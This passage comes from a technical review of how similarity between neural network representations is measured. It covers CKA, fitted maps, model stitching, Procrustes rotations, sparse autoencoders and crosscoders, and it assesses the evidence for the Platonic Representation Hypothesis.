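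The theorem's condition on overlapping directions is also hard to meet. In one of the paper's experiments, the sparse autoencoders had 16,384 feature directions in a 1,024-dimensional space, with 128 active for each input. The Welch bound, a standard geometric limit, implies that some pair of these directions must have an inner product of at least 0.03 in absolute value. The theorem's bound on interference is then at least 128 × 0.03, or about 4, but it must be below 1 for the proof to apply. Real interference is probably much smaller because positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel, so the mechanism may work even where the proof does not apply.

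The scatter between the distances of pretrained models fits this explanation better than the one based on different objectives, but noise and missing details in captions could also produce it. A direct test would have to identify the same attribute in two models, measure how strongly each encodes it, and check whether the differences in strength predict which distances disagree.

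## Matches produced by fitted maps and learned dictionaries

CKA, RSA and neighbour overlap compare two representations directly. Researchers can also train a map from one model's representation space to the other's and compare the results, or break each representation down into learned features and compare those. In both cases, the training can create agreement between the models or hide it.

### Regression with too many features

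The simplest fitted map is a linear regression. For each neuron in model B, it finds the weighted sum of model A's neurons that comes closest to that neuron's activations across the inputs. The score is the share of B's variance that these sums explain.

If the two models have nothing in common, p neurons in A still explain, on average, a fraction p/(n − 1) of B's variance on the n inputs used for fitting, as with CCA. With 1,000 inputs, 500 unrelated neurons explain about half of the variance and 999 explain all of it.

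The first defence is to fit the weights on one set of inputs and compute the score on another. Accidental correlations don't recur on new inputs, so the apparent match disappears. If A's neurons are independent Gaussian noise, weights fitted to 500 of them give about twice the error on new inputs as always predicting B's average. Weights fitted to 900 neurons give about ten times the error of predicting the average. Ridge regression reduces this error by penalising large weights, which pulls the predictions towards the average.

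A map that is too flexible can score well even on held-out data without showing that two models are similar. Model B computes its representation from the input, so any representation that preserves the input, including raw pixels, contains enough information to reconstruct B's. A sufficiently flexible map from pixels to B's representation would be a copy of B and would score perfectly on new images. Researchers have to restrict the map to learn about the models, because otherwise a high score can reflect what the map has learned rather than what the two representations have in common.

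A rotation is much more restricted than a linear regression because it preserves every distance. It can fit perfectly only if the two models already place the inputs at the same distances from each other. It still has many adjustable parameters. Between two spaces of 4,096 dimensions, a rotation has 8.4 million, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted linear map.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) mapped representations between language models that had each been trained on a different language, then checked whether the nearest representation in the target model belonged to the correct translation. It did 0.2 percent of the time without a map and 88.7 percent of the time with a rotation. Affine maps and small neural networks, which are more flexible than rotations, had lower squared error on all 36 language pairs (0.44 and 0.46 on average, against 0.69 for the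 rotation), but they found the correct translation less often. The paper attributes this to the maps reducing the error by stretching some directions and squeezing others, which distorts the angles between representations. The map with the smallest error therefore doesn't always best preserve what the models share.

### Stitching two networks together

In model stitching, researchers evaluate a fitted map by whether the second network still works. They take the early layers of one trained network, the sender, and the later layers of another, the receiver. They freeze both parts and train only a small layer, the stitch, between them. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver on its own, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

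Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak made it popular as a similarity measure in 2021. Bansal et al. applied the same linear map at every position in the image to limit what the stitch could learn. They could stitch together networks that differed in their random starting weights or training objectives, and argued that networks with very different representations would fail the test. They took the results as support for the idea that all successful networks arrive at roughly the same representations.

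In 2022, *Model Stitching* reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitching small image networks together. Stitching worked even when a late layer of the sender fed into a much earlier layer of the receiver, although those layers should compute different things.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can detect a difference they had built into two networks. They used images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour per digit. One network had learned to classify by colour and ignore the digit, and the other had learned the reverse. Stitching the colour network into the digit network worked at every layer they tried, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

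The colour network might still have passed on some information about the shapes, even though its task didn't require it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained and tested the stitch on plain patches of colour without digits. The receiving network had been trained only on greyscale digits, which it classified with 99 percent accuracy. After stitching, the combined network classified the colours with 100 percent accuracy at every layer.

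They then replaced the sender's representations with ten random vectors, one for each class, and 6,000 noisy copies of each. These could also be stitched into the digit network with full accuracy. The table shows similar tests on larger networks. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the receiver's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

| Sender → receiver | Stitch before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before final layer | Baseline |
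|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs → photographs with altered textures | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Photographs with altered textures → photographs | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |
| Photographs, ten classes → birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise → photographs | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |

Smith and colleagues think stitching works in these cases because the sender's representations form well-separated clusters. When they added more noise around each random vector, the clusters began to overlap and accuracy fell.

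Clusters bring back the problem of having more features than inputs. A linear map can send any ten linearly independent points to any ten targets. If 60,000 representations lie in ten tight clusters, there are in effect only ten inputs, and the layer has far more than ten dimensions. The stitch then only has to move the ten cluster centres to places that the receiver assigns to the right classes. Testing on held-out images doesn't reveal the problem, because they fall into the same ten clusters. The stitch can even match clusters to the wrong classes. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and trained the stitch to label each digit as the next one up, and this also worked, especially in the later layers.

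The tests with noise and plain colours depart from the 2021 method because they train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned. The test with coloured digits follows that method, but its sender might pass on information about shape. Together, the tests still show that stitching can succeed when the two networks use different information. Failure is also hard to interpret, since a suitable map may exist that training did not find.

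### Stricter forms of stitching

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a network with random weights as a control to measure unwanted learning by the stitch. If a random sender does nearly as well as a trained one, the stitch or the receiver accounts for most of the stitched network's performance.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the images used to train the stitch:

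1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation is almost the same as for the original image.
2. Train the stitch on these lookalikes, with the receiver's own response to each lookalike as the target.
3. Test the combined network on ordinary images, and measure how well it agrees with the receiver's predictions.

If the sender recognises cats only by one coloured pixel, a lookalike of a cat must have the right pixel, but the rest can be noise. The receiver, which relies on the animal's appearance, responds to that noise in a way unrelated to cats. The stitch learns these useless responses and fails on real images. If both networks rely on the animal's appearance, the lookalikes preserve the features the receiver uses.

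In tests on networks trained on CIFAR-10, ordinary stitching showed close agreement in the deep layers between a network that relied on a coloured pixel and a normal one. This happened even when the stitch was trained to reproduce the receiver's internal representation instead of the correct labels. With lookalikes, agreement between these two networks dropped to chance. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights also lost some agreement, but they kept much more of it.

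The lookalikes might have been poor images that no network could use, so the researchers also trained the stitch to predict each original image's correct label. Training on lookalikes then worked about as well as training on real images, so the lookalikes preserved the information that the sender used.

The test may be too strict for some purposes. Lookalikes start as noise and can be unlike any photograph, so two networks could respond differently to them and still use the same cues on real images. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard of functional similarity exists to settle the question. They tested only image classifiers.

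### One rotation and one scale

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a restricted map with a test of whether one language model can use another's internal state. Given the prompt "The capital of Germany is", a model answers "Berlin". The researchers then replace its state at "Germany" with a second model's state at "France", mapped into the first model's space. The transfer succeeds if the first model now answers "Paris".

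The map has the form

mapped state = μ_B + s · R(z − μ_A)

where z is the state of the donor model A, μ_A and μ_B are the average states of the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation (or reflection), and s is the ratio of the two models' overall spreads. A standard formula, the one behind Procrustes distance, gives R directly, without the trial and error used to train a stitch. If the two models differ in width, R becomes the nearest equivalent of a rotation between spaces of different dimension.

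The researchers tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, which came from eight families and had between 1.5 and 27 billion parameters. They used 16 kinds of facts, such as capitals and authors, and included only facts that both models in a pair got right. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers on a second set, and measured success on a third. No subject appeared in more than one set.

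The median success rate over the 20 pairs was 41 percent, with a range of 34 to 46 percent. The swap often fails even without a second model. When the researchers inserted the recipient's own state for "France", the median success rate was 55 percent, which is a better baseline than 100 percent. Across the pairs, the rotated states succeeded 60 to 93 percent as often as the recipient's own states. Random rotations, and rotations fitted to shuffled facts, succeeded at most 2.2 percent of the time.

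Between models of the Qwen2.5 family, the rotated states kept 60 to 69 percent of the success of the recipient's own states. They kept 81 percent from DeepSeek-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different developers, so the transfer is not explained by the models belonging to the same family.

More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation:

| Map | Pairs where it was better | No significant difference | Pairs where it was worse |
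|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Ridge regression, rescaled | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Rotation after equalising the variance of all directions | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Small neural network | 1 | 8 | 11 |

Ridge regression seems to do worse largely because it pulls its predictions towards the average, which shrinks them. Restoring their scale reduced the number of pairs where it was worse from 11 to 3. A rotation scaled to minimise squared error also shrinks its output, and it was worse in 13 pairs and better in none.

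### What the transfer of facts shows

This design avoids several of the problems with stitching. The map isn't trained to produce the right answer, so it can't learn the task as a stitch can. A rotation also preserves the distances between clusters, so it can't move them to arbitrary places. The test subjects were not used for fitting, and the layers were chosen on separate data, so neither overfitting nor the search for layers explains the result. The recipient's later layers must also use the inserted state to produce the new answer, so the models can't agree only in directions that have no effect on behaviour, as they could despite a high CKA score.

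Splitting the facts by subject can still leave other subjects with the same answer in the fitting set, so matching broad groups of subjects may be enough for some kinds of fact. Splitting by answer would test for this.

A rotation between only the 256 strongest principal directions of each model kept a median of 74 percent of the full rotation's accuracy. The models therefore share much of what the task needs in a small part of their spaces, but this result gives little information about the thousands of remaining directions.

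EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026) reports that, in another test, the mapped states recovered 18 percent of the facts that a recipient model had stored but could not recall, while controls recovered at most 1.1 percent. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recall can fail because a model represents the subject badly, even when its weights contain the fact. That conclusion follows only if the donor's state identifies the subject without already containing the answer.

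All the models in these tests were language models, so the results are not direct evidence about agreement between images and text. Each swap replaced only one state, at the last word of the subject, and the tests used only facts that both models knew. A large share of these facts are probably about well-known subjects, which models may represent more similarly than obscure ones, just as they represent common words more similarly than rare ones. A success rate of 41 percent also does not show convergence, which would require the rate to rise as models get larger or more capable.

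*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) draws the much wider conclusion that networks are converging on the same neurons and that developers are paying for copies of nearly the same AI. But a rotation mixes a layer's neurons together. If two models had the same neurons, reordering them would be enough to match the models. A test of factual recall also can't show that models share other abilities.

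*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. It fitted rotations between two language models on 500 prompts and used them to transfer directions that change a model's behaviour. Random maps, maps between the wrong layers and unrelated directions had no clear effect. The paper claims only that such transfers work between these two models, not that different architectures share a single coordinate system. Cheng and colleagues provide some evidence for a shared system, because rotating from one model to another through a third kept a median of 99 percent of the direct rotation's accuracy. If each rotation relied on a different accidental match, the errors should have accumulated.

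### Dictionaries that depend on the seed

A fitted map can show that two models match without showing which features they share. To find these, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. An encoder turns the activations a into a list z that is much longer than a but mostly zeros. A decoder multiplies each entry zⱼ by a learned direction dⱼ and adds up the results. In the original version, training minimises

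‖a − Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

The first term measures how well the features reconstruct the activations. The second, called an L1 penalty, keeps most entries of z at zero. Newer TopK versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest entries.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the dictionary's directions correspond to features the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone can't separate them. For example, a dictionary trained only on ordinary birds could use one feature for beaks and another for feathers, or a single feature for both.

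Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the dictionary depends on chance. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They then matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

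In Pythia-160M, a small language model, 42 percent of about 33,000 features were shared, compared with only 30 percent of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. Chance matches are not a concern at this threshold, because in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best of 33,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15 with a given feature. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one were absent from the other eight. Many of these features had a clear meaning, so one dictionary does not list everything a model represents.

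More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, though reconstruction improves much sooner. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for the language model Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of the features matched under a strict criterion, compared with 29 percent after 50 million tokens.

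Much of the disagreement between dictionaries may come from dividing the same space in different ways. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier findings that the spaces spanned by features stay similar even when individual features do not, and that unstable features lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Two dictionaries could describe the same plane with different pairs of axes, and one-to-one matching would count all four directions as unshared.

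Comparisons between models therefore need a same-model ceiling. If two dictionaries for one model share 30 percent of their features, finding the same share between two different models is not evidence that the models differ.

### Features that only seem to be missing

Researchers can avoid matching two dictionaries by training a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for both models. For each input, it computes one list of feature strengths fⱼ, then reconstructs each model's activations from that list using that model's own set of directions. When a feature's direction has a length near zero in one model, researchers have concluded that only the other model uses the feature.

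Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders in 2024 and used them to compare a base language model with the version later trained for chat. They found features whose direction vanished in the base model and suggested that chat training had introduced them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that many such features come from the L1 penalty, which for each input adds

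λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

to the training loss. The penalty can make a shared feature look specific to the chat model in two ways.

First, the crosscoder's sparsity penalty can shrink a weak direction to zero. If a single feature contributes h to a model's activations, the crosscoder represents it with the contribution x that minimises (h − x)² + λx, which is h − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. Suppose λ is 1 and the feature contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. The crosscoder then assigns it 0.5 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, so the feature appears to be missing from the base model when it is actually half as strong there.

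Second, the penalty does not favour one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with directions in both models adds λf(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) to the penalty. A "base-only" feature and a "chat-only" feature that are active on the same inputs add the same amount, λf‖d(base)‖ + λf‖d(chat)‖. Training can therefore split one concept into two features that each seem to belong to a single model.

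To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature explained the base model's activations, treating the part that the crosscoder had reconstructed separately from the part it had missed. If a feature helps explain the missed part, the crosscoder has probably shrunk it to zero. If it helps explain the reconstructed part, the crosscoder has probably split it.

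An L1 crosscoder trained on a middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, and most of them failed the test. A second crosscoder used BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features per batch of inputs. This removes the pressure on directions to shrink, and a concept split into two features takes up two of the fixed number of places instead of one. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test.

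A causal test supported the difference. The researchers added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine words or word fragments of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest.

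This bias makes two models look more different than they are, so it understates convergence. The test compared two versions of one model, but the L1 penalty has the same form for any pair. Because a crosscoder gives each model its own directions, it can compare architectures of different widths, and the penalty could split features shared by unrelated models too. Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues could not tell whether a chat-specific feature was new or an old one that had become active on different inputs. Paulo and Belrose also found that TopK autoencoders were less consistent between seeds than L1 ones, so BatchTopK, which avoids false differences in a crosscoder, may give less stable features.

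### Sparse features that align better than dense ones

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* uses sparse autoencoders to argue that shared attributes explain the similarity between models. The paper compares neighbour overlap between models on COCO items using the original dense representations and using the autoencoders' sparse lists of feature strengths. Overlap was usually higher for the sparse lists, particularly between image and text models. Most exceptions were pairs of models that handle the same kind of data.

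Each autoencoder was trained on a single model, so the increase is not due to fitting one model to another. Nor is it due to chance agreement, since neighbour overlap has the same chance baseline for dense and sparse representations. In a separate test, the researchers matched the features of two models one to one and found a correlation thousands of standard deviations above its value for shuffled items. This shows that the sparse features of different models are related, but it does not explain why they align better than the dense representations.

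The autoencoders may have found attributes that the models share. It is also possible that almost any sparse code would improve the match, for instance by setting small, noisy contributions to zero. Part of the gain might come from preprocessing. The researchers removed every feature active on more than 10 percent of the items, which could discard much of what all the representations in a model have in common. Centring the dense representations has a similar effect, so it may account for part of the same gain.

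A control dictionary with random directions and the same size, sparsity and filtering as the trained one would distinguish between these explanations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that such a control could do surprisingly well. When the researchers fixed the encoder or decoder at random values, the autoencoders were only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones at a test of whether five features can identify a concept. When they let the random decoder directions change slightly, reconstruction was about as good as with full training, and sometimes better.

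If random dictionaries raised neighbour overlap as much as trained ones, the gain would be an effect of sparse coding in general. A larger gain from trained dictionaries would be evidence for shared attributes if it also held against centred dense representations and on items not used for training. Repeating the comparison with several seeds would show whether the result depends on a particular dictionary. It may not, because neighbour overlap depends on which items have similar lists of features, and two dictionaries can group the same items together even when their individual features differ.

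## How similarity measures are tested

Researchers can't look up the true similarity of two networks, so they test measures on cases where they have some other basis for saying what the score should be. Each kind of test rests on its own assumption.

A known-null test applies a similarity measure to representations with nothing in common, such as independent random numbers, and checks that the score is zero. Tests of this kind revealed that width affects CKA scores. Researchers can be sure the representations are unrelated because they generate the data themselves, but a formula that always returned zero would also pass.

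A fuller test is to build representations with a known similarity and check whether a measure recovers it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) built pairs of 64-dimensional representations with a preset correlation between 0.1 and 0.9, fitted maps between them on 50,000 points, and scored the maps on other points. Rotations recovered the preset correlation with an average error of −0.004. Unrestricted linear maps overestimated it by 0.063 on average, and gave 0.399 when the true value was 0.3. Unlike the representations in real layers, these had equal variance in every direction.

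A known-match test compares networks that differ only in their random seed, and requires each layer to score highest with its counterpart. Kornblith and colleagues used this test to compare CKA with the CCA family. The test assumes that the seed makes no important difference.

Functional tests check whether similarity scores track differences in how the networks behave. This assumes that the chosen behaviour depends on the representation being compared. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* points out that the information available in a representation may have little to do with what the rest of the network uses. Its tests therefore disable groups of neurons and measure the effect on the network's performance.

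### Deleting directions until the score reacts

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced functional testing in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They wanted measures to be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific enough not to respond to other changes.

The testing began with two informal checks on BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. The first compared copies trained from different random seeds. PWCCA rated layer 7 of one copy as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 7 and 4, or layers 7 and 10, of the same network.

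The second check compared BERT's last layer with what remained of it as its principal directions were deleted, weakest first. A measure counted as detecting the change once this distance exceeded its typical distance between models trained from different random seeds. The accuracy of a probe for sentence sentiment was used to gauge how much useful information had been lost. It was 80 percent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50 percent.

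| Measure | Directions deleted before it reacted | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not react until only about 23 of the 768 directions were left. The cause is the squaring of variances. If λᵢ are the variances, deleting directions leaves a CKA with the original of

√(Σ λᵢ² over the kept directions / Σ λᵢ² over all directions)

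The corresponding quantity for Procrustes distance, with both representations scaled to length 1, uses λᵢ instead of λᵢ². In the earlier example of one direction with a variance of 100 and a hundred with a variance of 1 each, deleting all the weak directions leaves CKA at 0.995 but raises the Procrustes distance to 0.77, out of a maximum of 1.41.

### Scores against behaviour

Ding and colleagues then replaced these intuitions with a general procedure:

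1. Collect representations that differ in seed, layer or number of deleted directions.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference.
3. For each of the others, record its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | probe for question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
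| Seed and layer | probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted directions | probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Seed of the final training stage | misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Seeds of both training stages | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Seeds of both training stages | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance ranked first in only one row and last in none. It averaged 0.58 over the language tests, compared with 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. On image networks, Procrustes and CKA scored almost the same, and neither exceeded 0.06 when the task was to classify corrupted images.

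A known-match test can penalise a measure for detecting a real difference between networks. One experiment used 100 copies of BERT that shared their initial training and differed only in the random seed for the last stage. The copies performed alike on ordinary data, but their accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. PWCCA, which had seemed too sensitive to the seed, tracked these differences best.

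### What a match across seeds means

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared dozens of vision models using three measures: linear regression, Procrustes alignment, and soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons. Procrustes and soft matching both identified corresponding layers as the most similar, even between different architectures. Since the two measures are unaffected by very different changes, passing this test gives little reason to prefer either. Linear regression aligned the networks only slightly better than rotations did.

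In their audit, Kapoor and colleagues also tracked networks through their first ten passes over the training images. Nearly all the alignment appeared during the first pass, well before the networks classified accurately. They conclude that most of the match comes from shared images, architecture and early training dynamics rather than from the final solution to the task. A measure can therefore pass a known-match test by detecting similarity that has little to do with what the finished networks have learned.

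The choice of images also affects measured similarity. Early layers stayed aligned on 17 altered versions of ImageNet, while later layers diverged. In the later layers, alignment correlated with accuracy on the altered images.

### Twenty-four measures and six tests

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran the broadest comparison so far, with 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of its six tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions, among models that differ only in seed. The other four rely on design:

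- Models trained on correct labels should differ from models trained on random ones.
- Models that had a shortcut, an artificial feature that gives away the label, should differ from models that didn't.
- Models trained with different amounts of altered data should differ.
- Layers should become less similar as the distance between them grows.

The table shows part of the results, with BERT before the slash and the image network ResNet18 after it. The first and last columns are rank correlations. In the middle two, 1 means the measure separated the groups of models perfectly. Jaccard similarity is a form of neighbour overlap that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two sets combined.

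| Measure | Differences in predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Jaccard | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

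No measure was best overall. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Jaccard similarity did best for vision. Procrustes was consistently in the top half. Preprocessing also mattered. Two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they rescale each representation to length 1 scored 0.49 and 0.86 on BERT with random labels.

Klabunde and colleagues checked that their models behaved as intended, but they concede that nobody can fully control what a model learns. The benchmark compares models of the same architecture and, except in the layer-distance test, uses their final hidden layers. Its rankings may not apply to comparisons between models of different sizes, or between an image model and a language model.

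### Trained and untrained models

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, compared 19 vision models, some with random weights, on 20 datasets. They trained a linear classifier on each model's second-to-last layer and measured how similar the classifiers' decisions and errors were. The table shows how strongly each measure's scores correlated with this similarity in behaviour.

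| Measure | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear regression | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

These correlations are far higher than most of those for models that differ only in seed. One likely reason is that untrained networks behave so differently from trained ones that a measure can achieve a high correlation by separating the two groups. Procrustes separated them best, with a gap of 3.7 standard deviations between its average score for two trained models and its average score for a trained and an untrained one. The gap was about 0.6 for CCA and linear regression. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions.

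A correlation also doesn't change when every score is too high by the same amount. This helps explain how ordinary CKA could do well here on layers of 768 to 4,096 neurons, even though some datasets had only 160 images. A measure that does well in functional tests therefore still needs a known-null test.

### Optimising noise to score well

In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers rather than a collection of models, and adjusted them step by step to make them more similar to recordings from monkey brains. Along the way, they checked whether a decoder could read task variables from the numbers, such as whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion.

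On one dataset, CKA came close to 1, but the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. Linear regression had the same problem, and some versions had it even with held-out data and a penalty on large weights. Procrustes captured the weaker principal directions at much lower scores than CKA did.

They also looked for the score at which the decoder had recovered most of the task information, and found no common threshold. On one dataset, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 could be good for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8. When they optimised Procrustes and CKA together, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

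This data shows what is possible at a given score, but not what ordinary training produces. The same is true of the networks that Davari and colleagues trained to have CKA scores chosen in advance. Cloos and colleagues add that the results partly reflect the optimisation method.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defined similarity in terms of rotations, scaled rotations or affine maps, and found that models with near-perfect similarity reliably had similar accuracy. Models with low similarity scores often had similar accuracy too. A low score for two models that perform equally well is not necessarily a mistake, because they may do the task in different ways.

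### High similarity, different answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 16 language models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions, and compared the models' internal states at the last word or symbol of each question. The main analysis used 14 of these models, which form 91 pairs.

| Comparison | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
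| Easy problems (at least 10 correct) | 0.830 |
| Problems on which a pair gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which a pair gave different answers | 0.951 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 |

The models' representations were most similar on problems the models got wrong or answered differently. If similarity should reflect reasoning, this looks like a fault in the measure, and the study's design could produce such a fault. The study used ordinary CKA with only 201 hard and 224 easy problems. Under the Gaussian formula, two unrelated layers of 2,048 neurons would score 0.91 on 201 inputs. That chance baseline is a worst case, and it would be only about 0.1 with an effective dimension of 20, but without knowing the baseline, we can't tell how much of the 0.897 is due to chance. The number of problems with the same answers and the number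 with different answers also vary between pairs of models, and smaller sets have higher baselines.

Width can't explain everything, because neighbour overlap was also higher for hard problems (0.645 compared with 0.584) and its chance level was at most 0.05.

The mixture of subjects may matter more. Within each subject, the CKA gap between hard and easy problems was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions, 0.007 for common sense and −0.122 for mathematics. These gaps average 0.02, much less than the gap of 0.067 for all subjects together. If the hard and easy sets contain different mixtures of subjects, some of the 0.067 gap could come from how easily the models distinguish subjects.

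The other explanation is that the measure is correct and models with similar representations can still give different answers. For example, two models with identical final representations but different output weights will give different answers, and any sound measure should still rate their representations as identical. Usama and Chang interpret their results this way. They think the models process the question in the same way but reason about it differently.

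As evidence, they report that CKA fell from 0.875 in the layers before a model's "decision" to 0.274 in the layers after it. They placed the decision at the first layer where a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct. But they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

Usama and Chang also moved such probes from one model to another. The transferred probes were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that a probe relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of a model's answers. They conclude that models share information about correctness but don't use it, though a lead of about three points over guessing suggests that the models share little of this information.

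The wrong expectation is enough to explain why models can be similar yet give different answers. It doesn't explain why similarity would be higher on hard problems, and bias remains a serious possible explanation for that result. Using debiased CKA to compare equal numbers of hard and easy problems within one subject would show whether the difference is real.

The high similarity of untrained models is probably real, because neighbour overlap was higher for them too (0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained models). Networks with similar architectures can arrange the same text in similar ways before training. This is compatible with the results of Bo and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones, not untrained models with each other.

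## The argument that models converge, premise by premise

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis moves from a rising similarity score to a claim about what models have learned. The argument needs five premises:

1. Similarity scores rise as models become more capable.
2. Larger networks and wider searches over layers do not produce the rise.
3. The trend continues in newer and stronger models.
4. The scores measure the kind of sameness that the hypothesis claims.
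5. The models agree because they have learned the structure of the world, rather than because they share training data or objectives.

If only the last premise is false, models do converge, but perhaps on the habits of the people who fill the internet.

### Do scores rise with capability?

Huh and colleagues tested 78 vision models on 19 classification tasks and counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 percent of the best result among the 78. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and measured neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10. Overlap was highest among the models that solved the most tasks.

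The groups probably differed in architecture and training data as well as capability. Sixty of the models were ResNets trained with contrastive learning, most of them each on a different image set, and many of those sets were synthetic. Another 17 were vision transformers, which are usually stronger and had been trained on large collections of real photographs. Some of the agreement among strong models may therefore come from similar architectures and data.

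The better-known experiment compared images with text. It used language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and vision transformers of several sizes with five kinds of training, including DINOv2 and CLIP. At every layer, the researchers took the vision model's summary token and averaged the language model's states over the caption. They measured neighbour overlap on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, with k = 10, and compared the highest overlap across layers with the language model's skill at predicting web text.

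Overlap rose roughly linearly with language-modelling skill, and stronger vision models overlapped more with language models. The highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Overlap with DINOv2 also rose roughly linearly with the language models' results on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The relationship with results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was closer to a sudden jump.

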